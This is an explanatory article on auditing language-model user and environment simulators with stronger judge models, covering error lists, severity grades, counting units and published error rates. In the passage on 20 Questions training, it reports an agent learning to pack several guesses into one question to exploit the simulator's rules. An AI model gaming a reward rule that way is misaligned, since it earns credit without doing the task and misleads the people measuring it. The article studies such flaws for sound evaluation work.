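# Using a stronger language model to check a simulated user or environment: agreement, hallucination rates and the limits of model judges

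## Simulators, judges and why one model is asked to check another

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions as well as writing text, such as looking up an order, changing a booking or issuing a refund. To test or train an agent, developers need something for it to interact with, and in much current work they use a second language model, called a *simulator*. A *user simulator* plays the person talking to the agent. An *environment simulator* produces the results of the agent's actions, such as the text a tool returns or the new state of a database. The *agent under test* is the model that interacts with the simulator and whose performance the developers want to measure.

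A simulator can make mistakes, and then the test measures the wrong thing. Researchers therefore often have another model, usually a stronger one, read the simulator's output and count the mistakes. They then use the resulting accuracy or rate of invented statements as the evidence that the simulator works.

### Who uses simulators

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents. GPT-4 played the customer, working from a written instruction that the agent never saw. One such customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. The agent had a policy document and a set of tools. The tools and the order database behind them were ordinary program code, so the customer was the only part of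 the environment that a language model played. At the end, a program compared the database with the single correct final state and searched the agent's replies for the figures the customer had asked about.

A simulated customer words the same request differently on each run, which let Yao and colleagues measure how consistently an agent performed. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try. Its chance of completing a task in all of eight tries was about 25%.

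Other projects use a model to simulate more of the environment. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, used GPT-4o-mini as the environment for tasks where a sensible reply needed general knowledge, such as guessing games, murder mysteries and customer service. For Wordle, Minesweeper and other games with fixed rules, they wrote ordinary programs, which they found more reliable. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, used one small model to write the tasks, play the user, make up the tool results and grade the agent.

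### Why the simulator is often small

Real people would make better users than simulators, but *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) notes that testing with them gives up scale and reproducibility. Training needs many conversations because a reinforcement learning agent attempts each task many times, with a new conversation for each attempt. The training procedure then makes the better-scoring attempts more likely.

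In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play 20 Questions on 1,000 secret words, with 16 games per word and up to 20 questions per game. A single pass through the words takes 16,000 games and as many as 320,000 answers from the simulator. Tajwar and colleagues sampled 20 conversations for most of their tasks, which comes to almost 30,000 games for their 1,499 training words in 20 Questions. They report that their method uses more computation to sample conversations than to update the agent.

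A large simulator would make each of those answers slower and more expensive. Auzina and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough guide to its running cost). Even at that size, it took up one of their two processors. Tang and colleagues chose an 8-billion-parameter model and gave it four of their eight processors.

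Small simulators make more mistakes. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored simulated shoppers on how well they followed their instructions. With a plain prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 50.3 out of 100 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 73.1. (The larger model was also the judge, which may have raised its score a little.) Zheng and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter simulators on filtered conversations from a stronger teacher, followed by reinforcement learning. This brought them close to the large model's level at a fraction of the running cost. Anyone who uses this method has to show that the small model has learned to play its assigned user.

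### One exchange at a refund desk

An invented case makes the parts concrete. A shop wants to test an agent that handles refunds. The user simulator receives this text, which the agent under test never sees:

> You are Mara Lind. On 3 May the shop delivered your order, number 48213, for one electric kettle at $38. The lid was cracked. You want a refund to the card you paid with, and you will not accept store credit. Give the order number when the agent asks for it. Do not mention the lid until the agent asks what is wrong.

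The *scenario* consists of the private facts, goals and rules that the simulator has to follow. The simulated customer opens with "Hello, I'd like a refund for a kettle." The agent replies, "I can help with that. What is your order number?"

A faithful answer is "It's 48213." If the simulator writes "It's 77105" instead, the number is a *hallucination*, because it appears nowhere in the scenario and nothing said earlier supports it. The sentence is fluent and polite, so nobody who saw only the conversation would suspect it.

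The agent looks up order 77105, finds nothing, and correctly declines the refund. The test requires a $38 refund on order 48213, so it records a failure, even though the simulator made the error.

Simulator errors can also help the agent. If the shop refunds only faulty goods, the agent has to ask what is wrong with the kettle. If the simulator mentions the cracked lid in its opening message, when it should have waited to be asked, an agent that would not have asked can still pass. An error that changes whether the agent succeeds, in either direction, is a *critical error*. Many errors are harmless, such as a wrong delivery date that nobody uses.

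Even large models commonly depart from their instructions when simulating users. In *AURA* (2025), people read 50 τ-bench airline conversations and found that GPT-4o, playing the customer, departed from its instructions in 11 of them.

### What the judge does, and why it is a model

A *judge* is a separate model that receives the scenario and the transcript and looks for errors in the simulator's side of the conversation. A *flag* is the judge's verdict that a turn or a conversation contains an error. In the refund desk example, the judge would have to notice that 77105 and 48213 are different numbers.

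The judge's instructions can be narrow. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025), the judge gets the latest turn and one item at a time from the simulated user's profile. It must decide whether the turn contradicts the item or fails to show it where the context plainly calls for it.

Human readers can do the same work for a modest number of conversations. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 2,345 simulated user turns from 500 conversations. Of the 2,317 messages that were supposed to carry information the task needed, 98.6% did so correctly. An inspection of that size would cover less than 1% of the answers that one pass of Auzina and colleagues' training can produce. Each change to the simulator's prompt or model also requires new labels.

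The other reason for trusting a model to check a simulator is that checking looks easier than simulating. The simulator has to keep track of its goals, what it has already said and what it must hold back, while also writing a natural sentence. Zheng and colleagues attribute many of simulators' forgotten goals and dropped constraints to doing all of this in a single step. The judge only has to compare a finished text with a written reference.

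Whether checking a simulated customer is easier than playing one depends on the error. An invented order number is a mismatch between two strings. An omission is harder to detect, because the judge must first work out what the customer should have said by that point, and a scenario seldom settles that completely. It is therefore reasonable to presume that checking is easier for simple factual errors, but less so for other errors.

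Having a stronger model play the customer would take many more calls than using it as a judge. A simulator runs on every turn of every training conversation, while a judge can read a sample once. Tang and colleagues used their small model for all the simulation during training and showed the large one only 100 conversations.

### From human checks to model checks

Early on, people checked the simulator. In *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (February 2024), Hu, Liu and colleagues proposed a method for choosing informative questions and tested it on 20 Questions, simplified medical diagnosis, and car and laptop troubleshooting. GPT-4 simulated the environment. It was given the secret word, the patient's disease or the fault, answered the questions, and judged whether the final guess was right. To see how reliable it was, Hu and colleagues had people evaluate a random 10% of the interaction records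 from each dataset.

| Task | Replies during the conversation judged accurate | Final rulings judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | 93.7% | 100% |
| Medical diagnosis | 94.4% | 100% |
| Troubleshooting | 92.9% | 100% |

Hu and colleagues took these figures as support for their results, which seems fair for the final rulings. The earlier replies are more of a concern, because about one answer in sixteen in 20 Questions was wrong, and a wrong "no" early in a game can rule out the secret word for good. They published only the percentages, not the number of replies, so it is hard to say how precise the figures are.

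When GPT-4 was the simulator, there was no obviously better model to check it, since it was among the strongest of its day. Once researchers moved to smaller simulators, they could use a stronger model as the checker. Tajwar and colleagues added a judge, which was another model in some tasks and a program in others, to throw out conversations that the simulated environment had wrongly marked as successes. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) is a simple example of the later pattern, using GPT-4o to grade the replies of a user simulator trained from Qwen3-8B.

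GPT-4o is now well behind newer models. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran newer agents on a revised version of the English τ-bench tasks and counted failures more strictly than the original did. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 81% of the retail tasks and 87% of the airline tasks, compared with about 61% and 35% for GPT-4o in 2024. Skill at customer service is only indirect evidence of skill at judging, but a gap this large makes an audit by GPT-4o look dated.

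Audits in 2026 use newer judges. Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify whether the agent, the simulated customer or the test itself had caused each failure. For one agent on the Japanese retail tasks, it attributed 36 of 63 failures to the customer. Tang and colleagues used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses two judges to limit cost, the small Qwen3.5-9B during training and GPT-5.6-Luna for the final evaluation.

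### Three questions about a simulator

"Does the simulator work?" can mean at least three things.

- **Faithfulness:** does the simulator keep to its scenario?
- **Realism:** does it behave like the real users, or the real system, that it stands for?
- **Right results:** does testing against it rank agents correctly, and does training against it produce an agent that does well in actual use?

A judge that is given only the scenario and the transcript can check faithfulness but not realism, because it has no record of how the shop's real customers write. The simulated Mara Lind might earn a perfect score for faithfulness by always giving the correct order number immediately, in a complete sentence, while real customers paste in the wrong email or lose patience. Researchers can still ask a judge to grade realism. In *JFTA-Bench*, GPT-4o graded "fuzziness" and "naturalness", but such grades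 reflect the judge model's own assumptions about how a user sounds.

One way to test whether the results are right is to swap the simulator and see whether the conclusion holds. Auzina and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter agent against Qwen3-14B and then tested it against two much larger models. Its success rate was 36% with the original simulator, 31% with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 38% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Before reinforcement learning, it had scored between 13% and 17% with all three, so the gain was clearly not limited to the simulator used in training. In *TurnFlow* (2026), replacing the model behind the simulated user changed each agent's pass rate by at most four percentage points on the same 100 scenarios. These results are reassuring, but every replacement was another language model, so the simulators could all share a mistake that this test would miss.

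An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from a simulator that works as instructed. Auzina and colleagues instructed their simulator to declare the game finished whenever a question mentioned the secret word. Their agent learned to pack several guesses into one question, asking about a vegetable "such as, carrot, onion or potato". The simulator was following its rules, so a judge checking its answers against them would have found no errors.

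Poor realism may do little harm. Tang and colleagues argue that a simulated weather service need not return Seattle's true weather, as long as the agent learns to pick the right tool, pass the right city and date, and read the reply correctly. That seems right for learning to call tools. It is a weaker defence of unfaithful simulators, since Tang and colleagues still ask for consistent replies. At the refund desk, an order number that matches nothing in the database ruins the task.

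Zheng and colleagues warn against using the agent's success rate in place of an audit of the simulator, because a simulator that reveals too much or invents helpful details raises that rate. In their own tests, giving the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 a better method for tracking the customer's goals raised its behaviour score on airline tasks from 75.1 to 87.0, but the agent's success rate fell from 47.2% to 42.4%. On retail tasks, both rose. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) audits each simulated conversation, marks it valid, invalid or uncertain, and reports that verdict alongside the assistant's scores without using it to calculate them.

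## Deciding what counts as an error, and per what

A judge applies whatever definition of an error it receives, so the developers have to write the definition before they run the judge. If they settle it afterwards, the results will influence it. For example, after seeing a hundred flags for invented small talk, they will find it easy to decide that small talk doesn't count. The people who later check the judge need the same definition, because otherwise some of their disagreements with the judge will only be about what the word "error" means.

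A sensible procedure is to draft the list of errors from the rules in the scenarios and have two people apply it separately to about twenty transcripts. Where they disagree, they settle on an answer and add the case to the list as an example. Then they stop editing the list and run the judge.

### The twelve ARGUS criteria

ARGUS is a good starting point because Zheng and colleagues published their list of errors and the exact instructions they gave the judge. The judge reads a whole conversation alongside the scenario and gives a pass or a fail on each of twelve criteria, which are divided into four groups.

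| Group | Criterion | The simulator fails if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness and consistency | Hallucination | states a detail that neither the scenario nor the conversation supports |
| | State confusion | mixes up two orders, items or results |
| | Ungrounded confirmation | agrees to a detail from the agent that is wrong or missing from the scenario |
| | Cooperativeness | withholds a fact it knows when the agent asks for it |
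| Policy adherence | Constraint violation | reveals something too early, mentions its instructions, or accepts an offer that the scenario rules out |
| | Conditional logic | misses an "if this, then that" rule, or applies one when the condition has not occurred |
| Goal completion | Goal misunderstanding | pursues the wrong goal, such as an exchange in place of a refund |
| | Premature termination | ends the conversation too soon |
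| | Goal completeness | never makes one of the requests in the scenario |
| Format and protocol | Protocol failure | omits or misspells the marker that ends the conversation |
| | Mixed generation | mixes ordinary text with commands, or speaks as the agent |
| | Stagnation | repeats itself without responding to the agent |

A short program could do most of the checking for the last group. The other groups need judgement, even in a simple case like that of Mara Lind, the simulated customer who wants a $38 refund for a kettle with a cracked lid.

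Her order number is 48213, so a simulator that writes 77105 clearly fails on hallucination. It also fails on goal misunderstanding, because Zheng and colleagues' instructions list a wrong order number as an example of both. One error therefore lowers two of the four group scores. For the separate evaluator they used in training, Zheng and colleagues wrote a rule assigning each defect to only one check. Any list meant for counting errors needs a similar rule.

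When a simulator confuses two orders, the error is harder to spot than when it invents one. Suppose the scenario also mentions order 48377, for a toaster that works. If the simulator complains about a kettle with a cracked lid on order 48377, every detail in the complaint appears in the scenario, but the kettle belongs to a different order. A judge that only looks for details missing from the scenario will pass the complaint, so the list should include an instruction to check which order each fact belongs to.

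Suppose the agent asks, "And you paid by Visa, is that right?" when the scenario mentions only "the card you paid with". Zheng and colleagues' judge should fail a simulator that answers "yes" and pass one that answers "I'm not sure". This makes sense if the agent made the detail up, because a simulated customer who agrees to everything hides the agent's mistake. But the agent may have read "Visa" in the shop's database, in which case a real customer would agree. The cleanest solution is for the scenario to include any detail the agent is likely to read back.

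If the agent asks for an order number that is in the scenario and the simulator answers "Can't you look it up?", it fails on cooperativeness, even though many real customers would answer that way. If the customer has lost the number in the scenario, the right answer is "I don't know", and the simulator has to keep to it. *PIPA* (also known as *AURA*; Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated traveller instructed not to remember the reservation number. It complied at first, but when the agent insisted, it claimed to remember and gave made-up numbers.

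Revealing a fact too early falls under constraint violation, the criterion that simulators failed most often in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Mara's scenario forbids any mention of the lid until the agent asks what is wrong. If the simulator opens with "I'd like a refund for a faulty kettle," it hasn't mentioned the lid. But the shop refunds only faulty goods, so the agent no longer needs to ask the question that the test was designed to check for. A judge that takes the instruction literally will miss this error because the word "lid" doesn't appear. The list should name the fact to protect, which is that the kettle is faulty.

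Stopping too soon can be similarly hard to judge. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I refund $38 to your card?" and the simulator replies "Yes please, goodbye" and adds the marker that ends the conversation. The agent never gets a turn to issue the refund. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) found this error in the retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, and graded it as serious enough to make the task fail. Zheng and colleagues' summary of the criterion counts stopping before a reasonable end point as an error. But their more detailed instructions to the judge allow the customer to stop once it has *requested* everything on its list. The simulated Mara has done that, so a judge following those instructions could pass the conversation even though the simulator ended it before the agent could issue the refund.

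### Harmless inventions

A customer who writes "Sorry for the slow reply, I'm at work" has added a detail that isn't in the scenario. Zheng and colleagues' instructions allow conversational filler such as "Great" or "Thanks" and forbid invented order numbers, names, addresses and business constraints. "I'm at work" falls between the two. A strict judge would flag it because the instructions also call for zero tolerance of invented details, but a relaxed judge would not.

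*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a test of travel-planning agents, defined hallucination differently. Its annotators were to record one when the simulated traveller added a requirement or preference that was not in its script and so changed the task, such as "I need a gym". A stricter rule that counted every invented detail would have conflicted with the simulator's instructions. One of its nine communication styles called for long stories about previous trips and family history, but the script contained only the traveller's requirements, goal and manner of speaking, so the simulator had to make the stories up. However, the annotators' guide also included a general note that users should not invent information beyond the script, which could have led a careful annotator to flag these stories.

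A useful test is whether the agent's correct actions would change if the detail were different. "I'm at work" is harmless by this test, unless the shop has to phone the customer before it can issue a refund. But if the simulated user says "I've been at home all day" three turns later, that contradicts the earlier remark and should count as an error.

An invented reason for a return takes more care to classify. Suppose Mara's scenario only told the simulator to ask for a refund and did not mention a fault. An agent that follows the shop's policy will ask what is wrong, and the simulator has to invent an answer. "The lid is cracked" and "I changed my mind" are both plausible, but only the first qualifies for a refund, so the test result depends on which one the model happens to write.

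In that case the scenario's writer made the mistake, and adding the reason would fix it. Barres and colleagues checked their tasks and code for mistakes before assessing the simulator, because such mistakes can distort the assessment. Kim and colleagues found a real example in τ-bench, where some scenarios gave the customer's name without explaining that it was also the user ID, and the simulator sometimes did not infer this. They counted these misreadings as simulator errors but acknowledged that unclear instructions partly caused them. A separate verdict of "scenario unclear" would keep such cases out of the simulator's error rate and show which scenarios need rewriting.

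### How serious an error is

Barres and colleagues called an error critical if it prevents the agent from completing the task, and benign if it does not. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is a later test in the same family, set in a bank. Its annotators labelled every message from the simulated customer as error-free, benign or critical. It defines a critical error as behaviour that *can* prevent success even for an agent that does everything right, such as inventing verification details, giving contradictory constraints, or making requests that depart from the customer's goal.

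The difference between "prevents" and "can prevent" affects the count. In all eight errors in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the simulator ended the conversation with a transfer marker before the agent had carried out the transfer. Barres and colleagues graded this as critical only where it made the task fail, so they counted three errors as critical and five as benign. Annotators using Shi and colleagues' wording might have graded some of the five differently.

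Both schemes look only for errors that hurt the agent. Mentioning the cracked lid too early would count as benign, even if the agent would otherwise have failed. For a benchmark, an undeserved pass is as misleading as an undeserved failure. In training, an undeserved pass may be worse, because the agent gets a reward for skipping a question it should ask.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a simulated traveller was told to ask for trains after 23:30 and, if there were none, to drop the time limit. If that produced too many results, it was to ask for departures after 05:28 and then choose the earliest arrival. When the agent listed ten trains, the traveller skipped the narrower search and named the correct train itself. The agent booked it and passed. Zheng and colleagues tested five other simulation methods, and with each one their judge found at least one failed criterion in roughly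 half or more of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. These counts include errors that did not help the agent, such as a misspelt end marker, so they don't measure how many passes were undeserved.

An error list for the refund desk therefore needs three grades:

- **Benign:** the simulator gives a wrong delivery date that nobody uses.
- **Critical, against the agent:** the simulator gives order number 77105, and the agent cannot find the order.
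- **Critical, in the agent's favour:** the simulator reveals the fault before the agent has asked about it.

The last grade is the hardest to assign because an error may not have changed the result. If the simulated user says what is wrong before being asked, an agent that always asks gains nothing. To find out whether the error mattered, someone would have to rerun the conversation without it. An easier rule is to grade an error as critical whenever the simulator does something for the agent that the test was meant to check, and to label the resulting figure as potential harm.

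### Turns, conversations and errors

An error rate also needs a unit. Suppose that 2% of the simulator's turns contain an error and that the errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another no more or less likely. The chance that a ten-turn conversation contains no error is then 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.82 = 0.18

About 18% of conversations contain at least one error. A developer could truthfully describe this simulator either as 98% accurate or as faulty in nearly one conversation in five.

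Errors are seldom independent, because a simulator that has given the wrong order number once will probably repeat it, and some scenarios are harder than others. At a 2% error rate per turn, a hundred ten-turn conversations contain 20 wrong turns out of 1,000. The share of faulty conversations could be anywhere from 2%, if those errors fill two conversations, to 20%, if each falls in a different one. It is therefore better to count faulty conversations directly than to calculate their number from the error rate per turn.

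The list also needs a rule for counting repeats. If the simulator writes 77105 three times, it has produced three faulty turns, but only one invented fact and one faulty conversation. An omission, such as a request the customer never makes, has no turn of its own, so someone has to read the whole conversation to find it.

Some errors are possible only on certain turns. Qin and colleagues report that 4.0% of 198 responses, about eight, failed to reveal a requirement properly. The simulator could make this mistake only when it was instructed to reveal something. If, hypothetically, 50 of the responses carried such an instruction, the failure rate among those would be 16%.

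For a benchmark, the conversation is usually the right unit, because each one is recorded as a single pass or fail. For training data, the turn can be more useful. When Zheng and colleagues filtered the teacher's conversations for the first stage of training, they kept only steps without errors, including those from conversations in which the agent eventually failed. Where the budget allows, it makes sense to label both each turn and the whole conversation, since turn labels can be combined later but can't be recovered from a conversation label.

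### How the scoring rule changes the total

ARGUS combines its twelve criteria into one score in two steps. It first calculates a pass rate for each of four groups of criteria, counting a conversation as a pass only if it meets every criterion in the group. It then takes the harmonic mean of the four pass rates, which is 4 divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

The first step is strict because a conversation must pass every criterion in a group to pass that group. If a simulator passed each criterion in 95% of conversations, with independent failures, it would pass the four-criterion faithfulness group in about 81% of them (0.95⁴). The rate would be about 90% for policy adherence, which has two criteria, and about 86% for each group with three. The harmonic mean of these group rates is 86%, but only 54% of conversations (0.95¹²) would pass all twelve criteria. A paper could therefore report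 95%, 86% or 54% for the same simulator, depending on the rule.

The second step penalises a weakness in any one group. In Zheng and colleagues' own example, a simulator scores 0.95 on three groups and 0.35 on the fourth:

4 ÷ (1/0.95 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.35) = 0.665

An ordinary average would give 0.80, the same as for a simulator that scores 0.80 on all four groups. Zheng and colleagues want the second simulator to rank higher, because they think a reliable simulator should have no severe weakness hidden by high scores elsewhere. That is reasonable if a failure in any group ruins the test. But all four groups carry the same weight, so a simulator that omits the end marker in 65% of conversations gets the same score as one that invents order numbers in 65%. The refund test could still work without the end markers if the software around it can detect when a conversation is over.

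The combined score also differs from the share of conversations without errors. In the example, at most 35% of conversations can be free of errors, because 65% fail the weakest group. If the failures in the other groups all occur in different conversations, the share drops to 20%. Measuring how often the simulator behaved properly requires a count of the conversations that passed every group, which cannot be calculated from the 0.665.

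### Error rates from human readers

Several teams have had people count the errors in simulated users' messages. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation, and Shi and colleagues used two annotators who knew customer service. Qin and colleagues hired an outside annotation service, while Kim and colleagues themselves compared every message with its instructions.

| Study | Simulator | What the readers counted | Result |
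|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | GPT-5 | Responses that added a requirement or preference | 6.1% of 198 responses |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | Airline conversations with any departure from instructions | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| Barres and colleagues, retail | GPT-4.1 | Errors of any kind | 20 in 50 conversations, 6 of them critical |
| Barres and colleagues, airline | GPT-4.1 | Errors of any kind | 47 in 100 conversations, 13 of them critical |
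| Barres and colleagues, telecom | GPT-4.1 | Errors of any kind | 8 in 50 conversations, 3 of them critical |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Conversations with a critical error | 4 of 194 (2%) |

Barres and colleagues base their τ²-bench error rates of 40%, 47% and 16% on the number of errors, so the share of faulty conversations is lower if any conversation contained more than one. The caption of their results table lists no critical errors for telecom, but the table itself and the main text list three, or 6%. An appendix quotes one of them, so the caption is almost certainly wrong.

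These numbers do not support a ranking of the simulators, because the two studies counted errors differently. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both played customers in the τ-bench airline tasks (Barres and colleagues used a corrected version), and their figures are 22% and 47% respectively. Of GPT-4.1's 47 errors, 19 broke rules about the structure of the conversation, such as the rule against mixing tool calls with ordinary text. Kim and colleagues had no such category. Their four types of error were failing to follow up on an ignored request, contradicting an instruction, leaving out details and misreading the instructions. Without the structural errors, the τ²-bench count drops to 28, and those 28 may have come from fewer than 28 conversations.

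Changing the unit can reverse a comparison. GPT-5 appears far more accurate than GPT-4o when its error rate in COMPASS, 6.1% of responses, is compared with GPT-4o's rate in Kim and colleagues' study, 22% of conversations. Kim and colleagues' airline conversations averaged 7.7 turns with GPT-4o as the agent. At that length, if errors are independent, 22% of conversations corresponds to about 3% of turns. GPT-4o then appears more accurate, even though Kim and colleagues counted every kind of departure and the COMPASS figure covers only added requirements. Neither ranking is sound, because the tasks and instructions also differed.

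The lowest figure, 4 of 194, leaves out benign errors and errors that helped the agent. The same filter would cut the errors in the τ²-bench airline tasks from 47 to 13. Task design also affects the error rate. Shi and colleagues wrote explicit rules for what the customer should do at important moments. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check a mock phone run by ordinary code, so it did not have to remember or make up the phone's settings. Barres and colleagues credit this design for the lower error rate, and none of the eight telecom errors was an invented detail.

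Comparisons within a single study are safer, but similar totals can still include very different rates of one kind of error. In τ²-bench, retail had 40 errors per 100 conversations and airline had 47. For invented or misstated details, the counts were 2 in 50 retail conversations and 15 in 100 airline conversations, or 4 and 15 per 100. That difference matters to a developer who cares mainly about made-up order numbers. To compare two models as simulated customers, the developer would have to run both on the same scenarios and have the same readers check the conversations against the same list of errors.

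## Running the judge over the transcripts

Once the developers have settled their list of errors, they can run the judge in six steps:

1. Sample conversations across tasks and across strong and weak agents.
2. Give the judge the full scenario, the transcript and the tool results.
3. Ask one yes-or-no question for each criterion.
4. Require a quoted turn as evidence for every flag.
5. Allow the answer "uncertain".
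6. Fix the judge's model version and prompt, and save everything it writes.

There are reasonable alternatives at most of these steps, and some of them change what the final number means.

### Which conversations to sample

A simulator's error rate depends partly on the agent it talks to. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers 500 long booking tasks with exact instructions about what to try first and what to try next. They scripted which bookings would succeed, so each task had one correct sequence of requests, and a program could check whether the customer had followed it. They then varied only the wording of the assistant's replies. With the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the customer, 62.8% of the tasks went exactly as instructed when the assistant only named the task that had succeeded or failed. This rose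 to 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, because the customer no longer had to keep track of what it had already tried.

The same thing could happen at the refund desk. An agent that replies "I've found order 48213, one electric kettle" helps the simulated Mara Lind give the same number later, while one that replies "Found it" doesn't. An audit that used only the first agent would make the simulator look better than it is.

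Simulators can make fewer errors with a weaker agent. Yano and colleagues paired three simulators with three agents, and every simulator made errors in fewer conversations with the small Qwen3.5-9B than with the two stronger agents, possibly because a weak agent gives up sooner and leaves the simulated customer fewer turns to make mistakes in. Since it is hard to predict whether a weaker agent will raise or lower the error rate, it is best to include several agents and report the rate for each.

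The sample should also include long tasks, because Teja and colleagues found that simulators followed their instructions less often as the number of steps grew. Within each combination of task type and agent, the developers should choose conversations at random rather than read only the failed ones, because a sample of failures can't contain any undeserved passes.

### What the judge reads

The judge needs the scenario to detect that 77105 is the wrong order number. It also needs the tool results, because only they show whether the agent got a detail such as "Visa" from the database or made it up.

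When the judge is only counting errors, it is safer to hide whether the agent passed, since a judge told about a failure may be more likely to report errors that explain it. In one of their audits, Yano and colleagues had to reveal the result because they were asking the judge to explain failures. They included the scoring details but told the judge to verify them independently.

The judge can read one turn at a time or the whole conversation. Reading one turn at a time is a smaller task and produces a label for every turn. Zheng and colleagues used this method for training, where they needed to reward or reject each step separately. But a judge that sees only the conversation so far can't tell that a request will never come, so it will miss many omissions. This method also needs a separate call for every turn. Reading the whole conversation takes one call and lets the judge see contradictions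 between distant turns, though it has more chances to overlook something in a long transcript. A good compromise is to give the judge the whole transcript with numbered turns and ask for the number of each faulty one.

The developers can also give the judge a reference answer. For the refund desk, this could be a short list of what the customer should do, which makes omissions easier to find: give the order number when asked, describe the fault when asked, and refuse store credit if the agent offers it. A complete example conversation is less suitable, because transcripts can differ from it in many harmless ways and the judge may treat the differences as errors. When there is only one correct sequence of actions, as in Teja and colleagues' tasks, a program can make the comparison instead of a judge.

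Reference answers can be wrong too. Tang and colleagues found this when they tested Qwen3-8B, their small simulator model, which also graded the agent. They gave it 410 attempts at tool calls with stored reference answers. Some attempts were correct copies of those answers and some were copies with deliberate errors. Qwen3-8B had written the rest, and a program labelled these by comparing them with the stored answers.

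The verifier agreed with these labels 87% of the time. It recognised 93% of the correct attempts, but 28% of the attempts it approved were wrong according to the labels. In training, an agent would have received full reward for those.

Tang and colleagues then read the 20 attempts by Qwen3-8B that the program had rejected. Ten were correct, but had been rejected because the program's matching was too strict (seven cases) or the stored answer was malformed (three). The verifier was right about 17 of the 20, so some of its apparent mistakes were mistakes in the reference, although 20 attempts are too few to say how many. The hand check covered only rejected attempts, so it could not reveal wrong ones that the program had accepted. The whole test also concerned grading agents, which may be easier or harder than finding errors in a simulated user's messages.

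### Yes-or-no questions or a scale

A yes-or-no question produces a verdict that someone else can check against the transcript. The refund desk needs questions like these:

- Does the customer give an order number other than 48213?
- Does the customer reveal that the kettle is faulty before the agent asks what is wrong?
- Does the customer accept store credit?
- Does the customer end the conversation before the agent has issued or refused the refund?

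A "yes" to any question means an error, which prevents confusion when someone adds up the answers. All the questions can go into one prompt, as long as the judge answers each separately.

A scale from 1 to 5 suits qualities that come in degrees, such as how natural a message sounds. It can also distinguish two simulators that both pass nearly every yes-or-no question, but readers cannot convert an average score into an error rate.

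For their audit, Tang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play every part, including the agent, in 100 conversations, and then asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score six aspects of the simulation on a scale. They did the same for another 100 conversations with "stateful" tools, whose results have to reflect earlier actions. For example, if the agent cancels an order, a later lookup must show it as cancelled.

| Aspect | Ordinary tools | Stateful tools |
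|---|---|---|
| Task generation | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| User simulation | 4.64 | 4.37 |
| Tool simulation | 3.77 | 4.82 |
| Final reward | 3.90 | 4.20 |
| Internal consistency | 4.37 | 4.72 |
| Overall fidelity | 3.88 | 4.36 |

Tang and colleagues took scores above 3.5 as a sign of healthy quality but gave no reason for that threshold. They published the prompts for their simulator but not the prompt for the judge, so a reader can't tell what separates a 3 from a 4. The average of 3.77 for tool simulation could come from 77 scores of 4 and 23 scores of 3, which would mean small flaws in every conversation, or from about 69 perfect conversations and 31 useless ones. Those two simulators would affect training very differently.

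The judge's scores also failed to predict which environment would train the better agent. The judge rated the stateful tools much higher as simulations, 4.82 against 3.77, but when Tang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-8B in each environment, the stateful one produced the weaker agent. That agent scored 51.2 on one set of single-turn tool-calling tasks and 1.0 on multi-turn tasks, compared with 72.5 and 7.9 for the agent trained with ordinary tools. They suggest that the stateful set-up was harder and that its much smaller collection of tools gave the agent less variety. The comparison shows that a higher judge score alone is a poor reason to choose an environment, though it doesn't isolate the effect of simulation quality.

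### Evidence and uncertainty

When the judge has to quote the faulty turn, a program can search the transcript for the quotation and discard the flag if it isn't there. A person reviewing the flags can also go straight to the quoted turn. *PersonaChatBench* required its auditor to give a short quotation and a location for each finding. For an omission, the judge can quote the line of the scenario that the customer never acted on.

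A judge can quote the transcript accurately and still reach the wrong verdict. For example, it might correctly quote "I'd like a refund for a faulty kettle" but be wrong to call it an early disclosure. Requiring quotations also doesn't help catch errors the judge misses, because a pass needs no quotation.

A judge that can answer "uncertain" does not have to guess when the scenario is unclear, but it may also use that answer to avoid difficult decisions. Reporting the numbers of valid, invalid and uncertain verdicts makes overuse visible. If a judge marks 90 of 100 conversations valid, 6 invalid and 4 uncertain, the share of faulty conversations is between 6% and 10% by its own verdicts, and a person can read the four uncertain ones to narrow the range.

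*PersonaChatBench* is the largest example of such an audit. It tested 20 assistants in six domains with simulated users, most of whom followed a private character description, or persona card. The auditor compared each conversation with the task facts and the card. Its instructions were to mark a conversation invalid if it contained a material contradiction, an invention or a leaked answer, and uncertain if there was too little evidence. A trait the user never showed did not count as a contradiction, and neither did a reasonable change of mind after an explanation.

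The auditor gave a verdict on each conversation in five of the domains, though in mathematics it had to choose between valid and invalid. It marked an average of 95.7% of conversations valid, with equal weight given to each of the 100 combinations of assistant and domain.

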